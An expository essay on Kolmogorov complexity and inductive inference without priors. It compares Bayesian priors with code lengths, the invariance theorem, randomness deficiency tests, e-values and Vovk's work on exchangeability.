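# Inference without prior probabilities: Kolmogorov complexity as a basis for induction, compared with Bayesian methods

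## What a prior is, and what it would mean to infer without one

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed data to general hypotheses or to predictions about unseen data. Bayesian inference is its best-developed mathematical form. The reasoner lists the hypotheses, gives each a probability before looking at the data, and revises those probabilities as data arrive. The starting probabilities are called the prior, and the method does not supply them.

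The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933. In the 1960s he proposed a different starting point, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a single object, such as a string of binary digits. Mathematicians now call this length the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x and write it K(x). Ray Solomonoff had reached the same idea a few years earlier, but according to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), hardly anyone noticed his work until Kolmogorov cited it. A long string with a short program has a pattern that a computer can exploit, while a string with no program shorter than itself has no such pattern. One can use this difference to test hypotheses, choose models and even make predictions. How far these methods can do without a prior depends on what role the prior plays in Bayesian inference.

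### Bayes's theorem and three heads in a row

Let H be one of several competing hypotheses and D the data. Bayes's theorem is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior. P(D | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if H is true. P(H | D), the posterior, is the probability of H after the data are observed. The denominator P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

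All of these terms assume a sample space, the set of all possible outcomes. For three tosses of a coin, it has eight members, from HHH to TTT. An event is a set of outcomes, and a measure assigns probabilities to events consistently. For example, "at least two heads" contains four of the eight sequences, so its probability must be the sum of theirs. *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability* (Vovk and Shafer, 2003) describes how Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms made probability theory the study of measures whose total is one.

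Suppose a coin of unknown bias p (its probability of heads) has come up heads three times, and we want the probability that the next toss is also heads. A uniform prior gives every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight. Under this prior, the probability of three heads is the average of p³, which is 1/4, and the probability of four heads is the average of p⁴, which is 1/5. The probability of a fourth head given the first three is therefore (1/5)/(1/4) = 0.8.

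Most coins are fair, though, so someone might put half of the prior on exactly p = 1/2 and spread the other half uniformly. Three heads have probability 1/8 under the fair coin and 1/4 under the uniform part. The posterior weight of the fair coin is therefore (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/8) = 1/3. The probability of heads on the next toss is the weighted average of the two parts' predictions, 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.7.

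Both reasoners saw the same tosses and applied the same theorem correctly. They agreed before the first toss, since each prior gives heads a probability of 0.5. More data also narrows the gap between their predictions, which are 0.917 and 0.912 after ten heads in a row. But a reasoner whose prior puts all its probability on the fair coin will still predict 0.5 after any number of heads. And many questions worth asking have to be answered with little data, closer to three observations than to three thousand.

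### The problem of the priors

Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Almost all Bayesians accept two norms: degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and new evidence should change them by Bayes's rule. The problem, as Lopez-Wild puts it in *Testing for Priors*, is whether any further norm favours one prior over another.

Subjective Bayesians, among them Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, hold that no single prior is correct. To them, a prior describes what somebody believes, and it only has to be coherent to be rational. On this view 0.8 and 0.7 are both good answers, for different people. But people often don't have beliefs as detailed as a prior requires. Lopez-Wild, who is broadly sympathetic to the subjective view, gives the example of a statistician estimating a distribution that could have any shape. The prior then has to cover a space with infinitely many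 dimensions. In practice, statisticians choose such priors largely because they are convenient to compute with.

Objective Bayesians such as E. T. Jaynes hold that two people with the same information should assign the same prior. The oldest rule for achieving this is the principle of indifference, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities. The result depends on which possibilities are used. Spreading probability evenly over the values of p gives the 0.8 above, while spreading it over the sixteen possible sequences of four tosses gives 0.5, because HHHH and HHHT are then equally probable and the first three heads carry no information about the fourth toss. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, a more careful successor, selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies constraints expressing what is known, with spread measured by Claude Shannon's entropy, but it still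 requires a space of possibilities.

By 1957, Solomonoff had remarked that probability theory shows how to get new distributions from old ones, but not how to get a distribution from real-world data. *On a Crucial Problem in Probabilities, and Solution* (Mugur-Schächter, 2008) reproduces his remark.

### Kolmogorov and "War and Peace"

Subjective and objective Bayesians disagree about which probabilities to assign to a sample space, but Kolmogorov doubted that there is always a sensible sample space. He raised this doubt in a 1965 paper on measuring information, published in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968). Two of the approaches were already in use. The first is to count the possible messages; if there are N, it takes log₂ N binary digits (bits) to single one out. The second is to assign probabilities to the possibilities, as Shannon had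 done, which gives a richer theory.

Kolmogorov accepted the probabilistic approach for problems such as designing a telegraph line for congratulatory telegrams, where the engineer deals with a mass of loosely related messages and can safely use observed frequencies as probabilities. He doubted that it could measure the information in "War and Peace". "Is it reasonable to include this novel in the set ...", he asked, let alone to postulate a probability distribution over that set? The alternative was to treat the book's scenes as a random sequence whose internal connections fade out within a few pages, which describes the novel no better. He had the same difficulty with the hereditary information needed to reproduce a form of roach. If the set of possibilities is every form of life that has ever existed on earth, the information comes to less than about 100 bits, a figure he called ridiculously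 low.

Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, has a shorter version. Dostoevsky wrote at most sixteen novels, so if those are the set of possible messages, "The Brothers Karamazov" contains at most four bits. The number goes up with a larger set, so it measures the choice of set.

A Bayesian can answer part of this objection by taking every finite string of letters as the sample space, which includes every novel, written or unwritten. But the Bayesian must still choose a distribution over those strings, and nothing about novels singles out one of the infinitely many available. Kolmogorov instead dropped the set and asked for the shortest program that prints the one text in question.

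Kolmogorov drew the general conclusion in a 1967 lecture at San Remo, published in English as *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1968) and in Russian in 1969. The lecture ends with two theses. The first is that information theory can and must do without probability theory at its base, so that its concepts apply to individual values. The second is that the concept of randomness can then be based on information theory, with a random sequence defined as one without regularities. Previously, information was defined in terms of entropy, and entropy in terms of probability. *Combinatorial foundations of information theory and the calculus of probabilities* (1983), which he prepared for a 1970 congress in Nice, is blunter. As Mugur-Schächter quotes its conclusions, the first is that "Information theory must precede probability theory and not be based on it", and the second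 is that every application of probability theory rests on a hypothesis that the description of certain objects cannot be shortened beyond some point.

Kolmogorov was questioning how probability theory is applied to the world, not his 1933 axioms. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) quotes another passage from 1983 in which he saw no need to change the construction of probability theory on measures. A standard account of how the theory applies defines probability as the frequency of an event in an endless series of trials, and he had objected since 1963 that real applications always involve a finite number of trials.

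### Three senses of "without a prior"

Kolmogorov's programme removes more than one thing from the usual picture, and the phrase "without a prior" can refer to any of them:

- (a) There is no sample space around the object. One measures this text or this string without first placing it in a set of texts or strings that might have occurred instead.
- (b) There is no prior over hypotheses. A sample space may be present, and each hypothesis may give probabilities to the data, but nobody assigns probabilities to the hypotheses themselves.
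- (c) There is no assumption that chance produced the data. The string may come from a coin, a novelist or a deterministic machine.

These are independent of one another, and familiar methods already have some of them. An ordinary significance test, which yields a p-value, assigns no probability to the hypothesis being tested, so it does without a prior in sense (b). But it needs a sample space, and it assumes that the data arose by chance if the hypothesis is true. A subjective Bayesian uses both a prior and a sample space but need not assume chance, because the probabilities are degrees of belief, and one can have degrees of belief about the trillionth digit of π, which involves no chance.

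Sense (c) fits views that Kolmogorov held from the start. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a study of his 1933 book, finds that he never thought every event has a probability. An event has one only relative to a repeatable set of conditions, and only if further requirements hold, which he did not state. The study conjectures that he had in mind gambling devices, statistical phenomena and physical theory, none of which includes a novel.

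The definition of K(x) satisfies all three senses because it involves only one string and one machine. But to judge whether a string looks like a record of coin tosses, one has to compare it with other strings, and Kolmogorov did this with finite sets. For N tosses with k heads, Vovk and Shafer explain, the set contains every sequence with that length and number of heads. The hypothesis is that the actual sequence has no description much shorter than the logarithm of the size of the set, so nothing distinguishes it from the other members. Using a set of alternatives gives up part of sense (a), but the method assigns no probabilities to them.

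Vovk and Shafer show that this is enough for some predictions. Suppose we know half of a long series of measurements, and we assume that the whole series is typical, in the same sense, of the set of all series with its length, mean and variance. Then the mean of the unknown half should be close to the mean of the known half. The argument requires no prior over hypotheses and no appeal to chance, but the person making the prediction has to supply a substantial assumption, that the series is typical of that set rather than another.

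### Code lengths and probabilities

Kolmogorov complexity is a length and a prior is a probability, so any comparison of the two needs an exchange rate. Coding theory provides one. A code assigns a string of bits, a code word, to each thing one might want to send. In a prefix code no code word is the beginning of another, which means that the receiver can read a message from left to right without any separators. Here is one for four symbols:

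| Symbol | Code word | Length L | 2^-L | Binary fractions that begin with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

The message 100110111 can only be decoded as BACD. The code words 0, 1, 10 and 11 would make messages shorter, but the receiver could not tell the code word 10 from 1 followed by 0.

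The price of doing without separators is that short words are scarce. Once 0 is a code word, no other word may start with 0, and half of all possible strings are gone. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits the exact statement to L. G. Kraft. Kraft's inequality is that a prefix code with word lengths L₁, L₂, and so on exists if and only if

2^-L₁ + 2^-L₂ + … ≤ 1.

The sum for the code in the table is exactly 1, so no fifth word can be added. The ambiguous code above has lengths 1, 1, 2 and 2, and its sum is 1.5.

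*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves the inequality with the intervals in the last column. We can read each code word as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The fractions that begin with a word of length L fill an interval of length 2^-L. Two such intervals overlap only if one word is the beginning of the other, which a prefix code forbids, so their lengths cannot add up to more than 1. Conversely, given lengths that satisfy the inequality, we can arrange them from shortest to longest and cut intervals of the matching sizes off the line from the left. The first L binary digits of each interval's left end are the code word. The same notes show that the inequality also holds for any other code whose messages have only one reading, so using one instead of a prefix code would not make any new set of lengths possible.

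Every prefix code defines a set of probabilities, because giving each word of length L the weight 2^-L produces positive numbers that add up to at most one. In the other direction, an outcome with probability P gets a word of length -log₂ P, rounded up to a whole number of bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states in its appendix that, up to this rounding, prefix-code lengths and probability weights are the same objects in different units. The code in the table corresponds to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a code that used two bits for every symbol would correspond to the uniform distribution. Rounding can leave some of the total weight unused. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to lengths of 2, 2, 3 and 4, whose weights add up to only 11/16.

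When probabilities are written as code lengths in bits, the products in Bayes's theorem become sums. The reasoner who put half the prior on the fair coin gave each of the two hypotheses a prior of 1/2, which corresponds to a name one bit long. Three heads have probability 1/8 under the fair coin, which adds three bits for a total of four. They have probability 1/4 under the uniform alternative, which adds two bits for a total of three. A difference of one bit is a factor of two in probability, so the posteriors are 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the alternative, as before. K(x) is defined using only self-delimiting programs, which form a prefix code, so it also converts into weights, 2^-K(x). Critics can therefore charge that a preference for short programs is a prior in other units.

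## Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Whether 2^-K(x) amounts to a prior probability depends partly on how much K(x) changes with the machine that runs the programs. Determining this requires including the machine in the definition of K(x).

### Plain, prefix and conditional complexity

Let U be a machine that takes a string of bits as input and, if it halts, prints a string of bits. Any input p that makes U print x counts as a program for x, or a description of it. The complexity of x relative to U is

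C_U(x) = the length of the shortest p such that U(p) = x.

One can think of U as the interpreter of a programming language, or as a decompressor. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, stresses that the definition involves no matching compressor. It requires a way to produce the string from a description, but not a way to find the description, and it sets no limit on how long U may run.

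This is plain complexity, written C(x) once U is fixed. Its flaw is that programs cannot simply be joined to describe a pair. If p is a program for x and q is a program for y, nothing in the string pq marks where p stops. When p is run alone, its length is available from the end of the input, but C(x) does not count the bits needed to specify that length. Prefix complexity, K(x), removes this problem by allowing only machines whose halting programs form a prefix code. Programs can then be concatenated, so K(x, y) is at most K(x) + K(y) plus a constant.

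Self-delimiting programs are slightly longer than plain ones. On a machine that copies its input, a plain program for a string of 1,000 bits can be the string itself. A self-delimiting program has to give the length first. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, and writing each digit twice and then adding 01 as an end mark takes 22 bits, for a total of 1,022. In general, K(x) is at most n + 2 log₂ n plus a constant for a string of n bits. *Relating and contrasting plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) gives a more exact relation: K(x) equals C(x) + C(C(x)), up to a much smaller error. Here C(x) is the length of the shortest plain program for x, and C(C(x)) is the length of the shortest plain program for the number C(x).

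Without these extra bits, program lengths could not be converted into probabilities, because the weights 2^-C(x) have an infinite sum. Each of the 2^n strings of n bits has a plain complexity C(x) of at most n plus a constant, so the strings of each length add at least a fixed positive amount to the sum.

Prefix complexity K also gives a workable definition of randomness for infinite sequences. A sequence is random if there is a constant c such that no program for any of its opening segments is more than c bits shorter than the segment. No sequence meets this condition for plain complexity C, because every sequence has infinitely many opening segments whose plain complexity is about log₂ n bits below their length n. With K, the condition picks out exactly the sequences that Per Martin-Löf had defined as random using statistical tests, as Shen proves.

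Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x when the machine also receives y. Kolmogorov defined the plain conditional version first and treated the complexity of a single object as the special case in which y is trivial. He thought it most fruitful to ask how much information one object conveys about another. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes one of his examples, the information in a translation of a novel relative to the original.

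### A pattern, π and a million coin tosses

Consider three strings of a million bits each. The first is 01 repeated 500,000 times, the second is the first million binary digits of π, and the third is the record of a million tosses of a fair coin.

A program for the first string needs an instruction to repeat 01 and the number of repetitions. The instruction has a fixed length, and the number takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits in self-delimiting form, which is less than 30 bits here. A program for the digits of π needs a longer instruction because it has to calculate them, but that instruction also has a fixed length, and the only other thing the program needs is the number of digits wanted. Going from a million digits to a billion makes the program about a dozen bits longer. It would be hard to distinguish the digits of π from coin tosses just by counting zeros and ones, but the digits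 of π have much lower complexity.

For the third string, the obvious program quotes the whole record, which takes slightly more than a million bits. Almost every possible record has no program much shorter than that, but nobody can confirm this for the particular record because no algorithm computes K(x), as a later section explains. Finding a short program would prove that the record has low complexity, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If the coin happened to produce the digits of π, which is possible but extremely unlikely, the record would have low complexity, because K(x) depends only on the string, not on how it was produced.

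### The theorem and its proof

No machine is best for every string. For any string x, Shen points out, one can design a machine that prints x when it receives the single bit 0. No one machine can equal all of these, because there are only two one-bit programs. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov therefore settled for a machine that is never worse than any other by more than a fixed number of bits. The invariance theorem states that such a machine exists:

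There is a machine U such that, for every machine V, there is a constant c with K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for all strings x.

The proof builds U and then reads off the constant.

1. Every machine V has a finite description v, written as a program in some fixed language. Choose a language in which programs are self-delimiting.
2. Let U read its input from the left until it has a complete description v, and then do to the rest of the input whatever V would do to it.
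3. Let p be the shortest program that makes V print x. If U receives v followed by p, it prints x too. So K_U(x) is at most the length of v plus K_V(x).
4. The length of v depends on V but not on x, so it can serve as c.

Suppose W is another machine with the same property as U. Each can simulate the other using a fixed number of extra program bits, so K_U(x) and K_W(x) differ by at most the larger of the two numbers for every x. Shen compares the construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file sent together with the program that unpacks it. For the programming languages LISP and Java, the bound is roughly the length of a translator from one to the other.

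Step 2 must be changed for prefix complexity, because U has to be a prefix machine even when v describes a machine V that is not. No algorithm can always tell whether v describes a prefix machine. But U can simulate V on all inputs in parallel and ignore any input that extends, or is the beginning of, another input on which V has already halted. A prefix machine never halts on two such inputs, so the change doesn't affect how U simulates it.

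The proof also depends on a strict form of imitation, in which a fixed string placed before any program for V turns it into a program for U. Solomonoff described this in 1964 and called the fixed string the "translation instructions". Being able to compute everything that U can is not enough, because a machine that requires every bit of a program to appear twice can do that, but its programs are twice as long and no constant bounds the difference. Kolmogorov required only that the complexities stay within a constant of the best possible. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, prove that the two conditions lead to the same complexities. For any machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, some machine that meets Solomonoff's assigns every string exactly the same value.

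The same reasoning applies when the object is written in a different way. If an algorithm f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) is at most K(x) plus a constant, since a program can compute x and then apply f. A novel therefore has nearly the same complexity in any two character codes, as long as simple algorithms translate between them. This stability is an advantage over the principle of indifference, under which probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities.

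### Most strings have no short program

Few strings have low complexity because there are few short programs. One binary string has length zero, two have length one and four have length two, so 2^k - 1 strings are shorter than k bits. Each can be a program for at most one string, so on any machine fewer than 2^k strings have a complexity below k.

There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301. Fewer than 2^990 of them can have a program shorter than 990 bits, which is less than one in 1,024. Larger savings are much rarer:

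| Length of program | Share of 1,000-bit strings that have one |
|---|---|
| under 990 bits | less than 1 in 1,024 |
| under 980 bits | less than 1 in a million |
| under 900 bits | less than 1 in 10^30 |
| under 500 bits | less than 1 in 10^150 |

At least one string of 1,000 bits has no program shorter than itself, since there are 2^1000 such strings and only 2^1000 - 1 shorter ones. Shen asks the reader why not to buy software advertised as shrinking every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. The same counting argument shows that no lossless compressor can do this.

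The argument relies only on counting strings and needs no assumption about chance. If we also assume that a fair coin produced the string, all 2^1000 outcomes are equally likely, and the shares in the table become probabilities. The probability that a record of 1,000 fair tosses has a program shorter than 980 bits is then less than one in a million. The limits also hold for every machine, with no unknown constant, although the compressible strings may differ from one machine to another.

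### Symmetry of information

In code lengths, the product rule for probabilities, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), is a sum. Kolmogorov and his student Leonid Levin proved that complexity obeys nearly the same rule. Bauwens and Shen (2011), in *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity*, state it as

C(x, y) = C(x) + C(y | x) + O(log n)

for strings of at most n bits, where O(log n) is an error no larger than a fixed multiple of log n.

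One direction is easy to prove, because a program for x followed by a program that computes y from x describes the pair, with a few extra bits to separate the two. Shen proves the other direction, that no description of the pair can be much shorter than the two shortest such programs combined, by counting. Suppose the pair has complexity a. An algorithm that knows a can list all pairs with complexity at most a, and there are roughly 2^a of them. If about 2^b of these have x as their first member, then y can be identified from x by its position among them, which takes about b bits. At most about 2^(a-b) strings, including x, can have that many partners on the list, so the position of x among those strings takes about a - b bits. The two positions together take about a bits. The logarithmic error accounts for the bits needed to state a and b.

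The amount of information in x about y is C(y) - C(y | x), the number of bits that having x saves in describing y. Having y saves about as many bits in describing x, a property called symmetry of information.

One of Kolmogorov's examples uses a table of 1,000 random decimal digits and a second table made by replacing each digit with the last digit of its square. Describing the first table takes about 3,322 bits, since each digit carries log₂ 10 bits. Given the second table, it takes only about 800. A 0 or a 5 in the second table can come from only one digit, but a 1, 4, 6 or 9 can come from two, so about eight digits in ten need one more bit. Knowing the second table therefore shortens the description of the first by about 2,522 bits. The second table takes about 2,522 bits by itself and almost none given the first, so the reduction is the same in the other direction.

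For prefix complexity, Levin later found a version that is exact up to a constant:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x, K(x)) + O(1).

The condition contains the number K(x) as well as x. Because no algorithm can compute K(x) from x, leaving it out can let the error grow to about log n. The condition could instead be the shortest program for x, which contains the same information as the pair x, K(x).

For a hypothesis H and data D, symmetry of information implies that K(H) + K(D | H) equals K(D) + K(H | D) up to a logarithmic error. This has the form of Bayes's theorem expressed in bits, with K(H) in place of the code length of the prior. K(H) is defined without assigning a probability to H, but it depends on the choice of machine.

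### How much the choice of machine matters

Whether the choice of machine matters depends on whether one makes it before or after seeing the string. Suppose two universal machines are fixed in advance, and their complexities never differ by more than c bits. For a string of n bits, the complexities per bit then differ by at most c/n. This difference shrinks to zero as the string grows, though the complexities per bit need not settle on any particular number. If c is 10,000, the bound is useless for a string of 1,000 bits, but for a string of a billion bits it is 0.00001. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the choice of machine is inconsequential in this precise sense.

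Now suppose we fix the string x before choosing the machine. From any universal machine U, we can build a machine V that prints x if its first input bit is 0 and runs the rest of its input as U would if the first bit is 1. V is also universal, and no string is more than one bit more complex on V than on U. Yet the complexity of x on V is one bit, even if it was a million bits on U. We can also raise the complexity of every string by k bits, for any k, by requiring k zeros before every program. Sterkenburg writes that, for a given string, the difference in complexity between two machines "can be literally anything".

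This is consistent with the theorem because any description of V has to contain the information in x, so the constant for translating from V to U is about as large as the complexity of x on U. The counting argument also limits how many strings can have short programs on any one machine. V can have a one-bit program for one chosen string, but a machine with short programs for a million chosen strings needs about 20 bits per program to tell them apart.

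Exact values of K(x) mean little without a named machine. Bauwens and colleagues note that plain complexity is always even on some universal machines and always odd on others. Comparisons between short strings also depend on the machine. For this reason, Shen concludes that asking whether 000100010001001 or 10010000000 is more complex "has no meaning".

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one machine without being arbitrary, but he expected the complexities given by reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If so, he argued, the complexity of "War and Peace" is for practical purposes a definite number. The novel has roughly three million characters. Experiments at Moscow State University, in which people guessed how literary texts continued, led to upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character for a reader who already knows the language and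 style. At one bit per character, the novel's complexity would be about three million bits, and a difference of 300 bits would be about 0.01% of the total.

Kolmogorov did not say which machines would agree so closely. Bauwens and colleagues suggest larger constants, of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on a rough analogy with the interpreters of early home computers, some of which fitted into a few kilobytes. With constants of that size, the uncertainty about the complexity of "War and Peace" would still be only about 0.3% to 3%. Kolmogorov may have been too optimistic about the constant, but his conclusion about the novel would still hold.

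Kolmogorov intended the theorem for quantities so large that the additive constant is negligible beside them. He wrote that it is meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. Three heads in a row are only three bits of data, so invariance gives no grounds for choosing between a Bayesian who assigns probability 0.8 to a fourth head and one who assigns 0.7. The constant can also matter for large objects when complexity appears in an exponent, as in the weights 2^-K(x) or in a significance level, because each bit of the constant then contributes a factor of two, however long the string is.

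## Testing a hypothesis by how far the data can be compressed

Few strings have short programs, so finding a short program for a record of coin tosses is evidence that the coin was not fair. This test does not require a prior probability for the hypothesis that the coin was fair, or a rival hypothesis to compare it with.

### Why one record of tosses can count against a fair coin

A fair coin gives each of the 2^1000 possible records of 1,000 tosses the same probability, so a record's probability alone cannot explain why some records contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair and others do not. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, illustrates the problem with a factory that sells shuffled decks of cards to casinos. Its quality-control department must block badly shuffled decks, but a good shuffle makes every order equally likely.

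The traditional answer is Cournot's principle, that an event of very small probability will not happen. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Antoine Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to state explicitly, in 1843, that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only in this way. Kolmogorov included a version of the principle in his 1933 book. Taken literally, the principle is false, because every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability 2^-1000 and one of them always occurs. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) therefore adds the condition that someone must specify the event before the trial. There must also be few such events and few trials, since one of a large enough number of improbable events may well happen.

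In practice, people also accept some evidence that nobody specified in advance. Shen imagines a record that looks random until somebody points out that the zeros and ones alternate in every third position. Most of us would stop believing in the fair coin, even if we had never thought of this pattern. Shen justifies this by arguing that there are few simple patterns, so the union of all simple events of small probability still has a small probability, and we can specify that union in advance. Kolmogorov complexity defines "simple" precisely as having a short description. A record that repeats an earlier one is also suspicious, however complex the earlier one was, so the relevant complexity is conditional on everything known before the experiment.

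### Randomness deficiency

Let A be a finite set with |A| members, one of which is the string x. For someone who knows A, singling out x takes log₂ |A| bits. The randomness deficiency of x in A is the number of bits that the shortest description saves compared with this:

d(x | A) = log₂ |A| - K(x | A).

The deficiency is near zero if x is a typical member of A, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. For a probability measure P, the corresponding code gives x a word of about -log₂ P(x) bits, so the definition becomes

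d(x | P) = -log₂ P(x) - K(x | P).

The two definitions agree when P gives every member of A the same probability. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, consider measures with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities, so that a program can receive P as input. They note that the deficiency can fall below zero by at most a constant, because the code based on P is one way to describe x.

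The test compares the string's complexity with -log₂ P(x), not with the string's length. If a coin lands heads one time in ten, each record of 1,000 tosses with 100 heads has a probability of about 2^-469. If such a record has a complexity of about 469 bits, it is typical of this coin, but its deficiency for a fair coin is about 531 bits.

If the hypothesis P is true, large deficiencies are rare. The proof has three steps.

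1. By the definition, 2^d(x | P) × P(x) = 2^-K(x | P).
2. The programs that K(x | P) measures form a prefix code, so by Kraft's inequality the right-hand sides add up to at most 1 over all x. The sum of the left-hand sides is the average of 2^d(x | P) when P produces the data, so this average is at most 1.
3. Suppose the outcomes with a deficiency of at least c had a total probability above 2^-c. They alone would contribute more than 2^-c × 2^c = 1 to the average, which is impossible. So the probability of a deficiency of c bits or more is at most 2^-c.

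Suppose we test the hypothesis that a 1,000-bit string came from a fair coin, and the string has a self-delimiting program of 900 bits. Under this hypothesis, every 1,000-bit string has -log₂ P(x) = 1,000, so the deficiency is at least 100 bits. A fair coin produces a string with a deficiency this large with probability at most 2^-100, or less than one in 10^30, so we can reject the hypothesis at any commonly used significance level. We do not need the exact value of K(x | P), because a shorter program would only increase the deficiency. But we can never use the test to certify that a coin is fair, because a short program may exist that nobody has found.

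The bound of 2^-100 holds on every universal machine, as long as we choose the machine before seeing the string. It also holds whatever the alternatives to a fair coin are. The quantity 2^d(x | P) is the ratio of 2^-K(x | P) to P(x), so it has the form of a likelihood ratio in which the weights 2^-K(x | P) take the place of a rival hypothesis. But the proof only requires that these weights add up to at most one, so we can use the bound without believing that they describe where the data came from.

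### Universal tests, p-values and e-values

Statisticians measure evidence against a hypothesis in two main ways, p-values and e-values, both calculated by a rule chosen in advance. A p-value is a number between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is ε or less is at most ε, for every ε. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Small p-values and large e-values count against the hypothesis. Vovk (2019), in *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness*, follows the statistician Glenn Shafer in interpreting e-values as the results of bets. A gambler stakes one unit at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true, and an e-value of 50 means the gambler ends up with 50 units.

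The proof above shows that 2^d is an e-value and 2^-d is a p-value. More generally, the reciprocal of any e-value, capped at 1, is a valid p-value. Converting a p-value to an e-value loses some evidence. One of Shafer's rules turns a p-value p into the e-value 1/√p - 1, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 9 rather than 100.

In 1966, Per Martin-Löf expressed Kolmogorov's idea in terms of statistical tests. A Martin-Löf test gives p-values that a computer can approximate from above, so if a p-value is below the chosen threshold, the computation will show this in finite time. Leonid Levin later introduced the corresponding tests for e-values, which a computer can approximate from below.

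Both kinds of test include a universal test, which is at least as strong as every other test of its kind up to a constant factor. It is easy to construct for e-values. An algorithm can list all the tests as E₁, E₂, and so on, and the sum E₁/2 + E₂/4 + E₃/8 + … is universal. This sum also has an average of at most 1 under the hypothesis, so it is a valid test. It is never smaller than 2^-k times the k-th test, so it detects any pattern that some test on the list detects strongly enough, whether the pattern is an excess of heads, a repetition or the digits of π. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that 2^d is such a universal test, so a string with a small deficiency d passes all of these tests, up to a constant factor for each.

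### Kolmogorov's Bernoulli sequences

The hypothesis that a coin is fair specifies a single probability measure. A more common hypothesis is that the tosses are independent and have the same unknown probability of heads, which makes the data IID ("independent and identically distributed"). A Bayesian would put a prior on the unknown probability. Kolmogorov instead compared the sequence with all sequences of the same length and number of heads, and called it m-Bernoulli if its randomness deficiency in that set is at most m bits.

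There are about 2^464 sequences of 1,000 tosses with 100 heads, so describing a typical one takes about 464 bits when the numbers of tosses and heads are given. If one of these sequences can be described in 400 bits, 64 fewer, it does not look like independent tosses of any coin, fair or biased.

Vladimir Vovk, who became Kolmogorov's student in 1980, found that the definition captures a slightly weaker property called exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if every order of the same observations is equally probable. Suppose 1,000 tosses contain exactly 500 heads in an order with no pattern. The sequence meets Kolmogorov's definition perfectly. But *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2026) calculates that the probability of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 independent tosses is at most about 2.52%, whatever the coin's bias. The sequence is significant evidence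 against independent tosses at the 5% level, but no evidence against exchangeability.

*On the concept of Bernoulliness* (2016), a translation of Vovk's 1986 note, divides the deficiency for independent tosses into two parts. One measures how untypical the order of the tosses is, and the other how untypical the number of heads is. The second part is at most about half of log₂ N, or five bits for 1,000 tosses. Kolmogorov was content to ignore differences of this size and once remarked that "we should not be afraid of logarithms", but five bits correspond to a factor of 32 in a p-value.

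The gap is far wider when each observation can take many values. Suppose seven observations are the numbers 1 to 7 in some order. An exchangeable source can produce such a result every time, by shuffling seven numbered cards. An IID source produces it with probability at most 7!/7^7, or about 0.6%, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the number of observations grows.

### Removing the unknown constants

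Universal tests are defined only up to a constant factor, and deficiencies only up to a constant number of bits. Vovk (2025) argues in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* that these constants make them unusable in statistics. Even a constant of 100 bits, at the low end of what Kolmogorov expected, multiplies a p-value by 2^100.

The 1,000-bit string with a 900-bit program has a p-value of 2^-100. On another machine, whose programs are 100 bits longer, the string may not be compressible, and its p-value would then be 1. Each test is valid if its user chose the machine in advance, but the two users reach opposite conclusions. The problem is worse at ordinary significance levels, because a p-value of 0.05 is only 4.3 bits of evidence and a p-value of 0.01 is 6.6 bits, so a theorem with an error of 100 bits is useless there.

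Vovk's solution is the functional theory of randomness, which he introduced in 2019. It studies the class of all valid tests of a hypothesis instead of a single best test, and it uses no universal machine or universal test. Equations between classes replace equations between deficiencies. For example, the division of the deficiency into two parts becomes the theorem that the valid e-value rules for IID data are exactly the products of a valid rule for exchangeable data and a valid rule for IID data that ignores the order of the observations.

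The main part of the proof takes any valid rule E for IID data and defines F as the average of E over all orders of the same observations. F does not depend on the order, and its average for IID data is still at most 1. The ratio E/F has an average of 1 over the possible orders, so it is a valid rule for exchangeable data. E is the product of F and this ratio, with no unknown constant.

The drawback is that someone has to choose a particular test before seeing the data, and that test may miss patterns that a universal test would eventually find. Vovk still values the algorithmic theory as a source of intuition. He uses it to discover results and then removes the algorithms from them.

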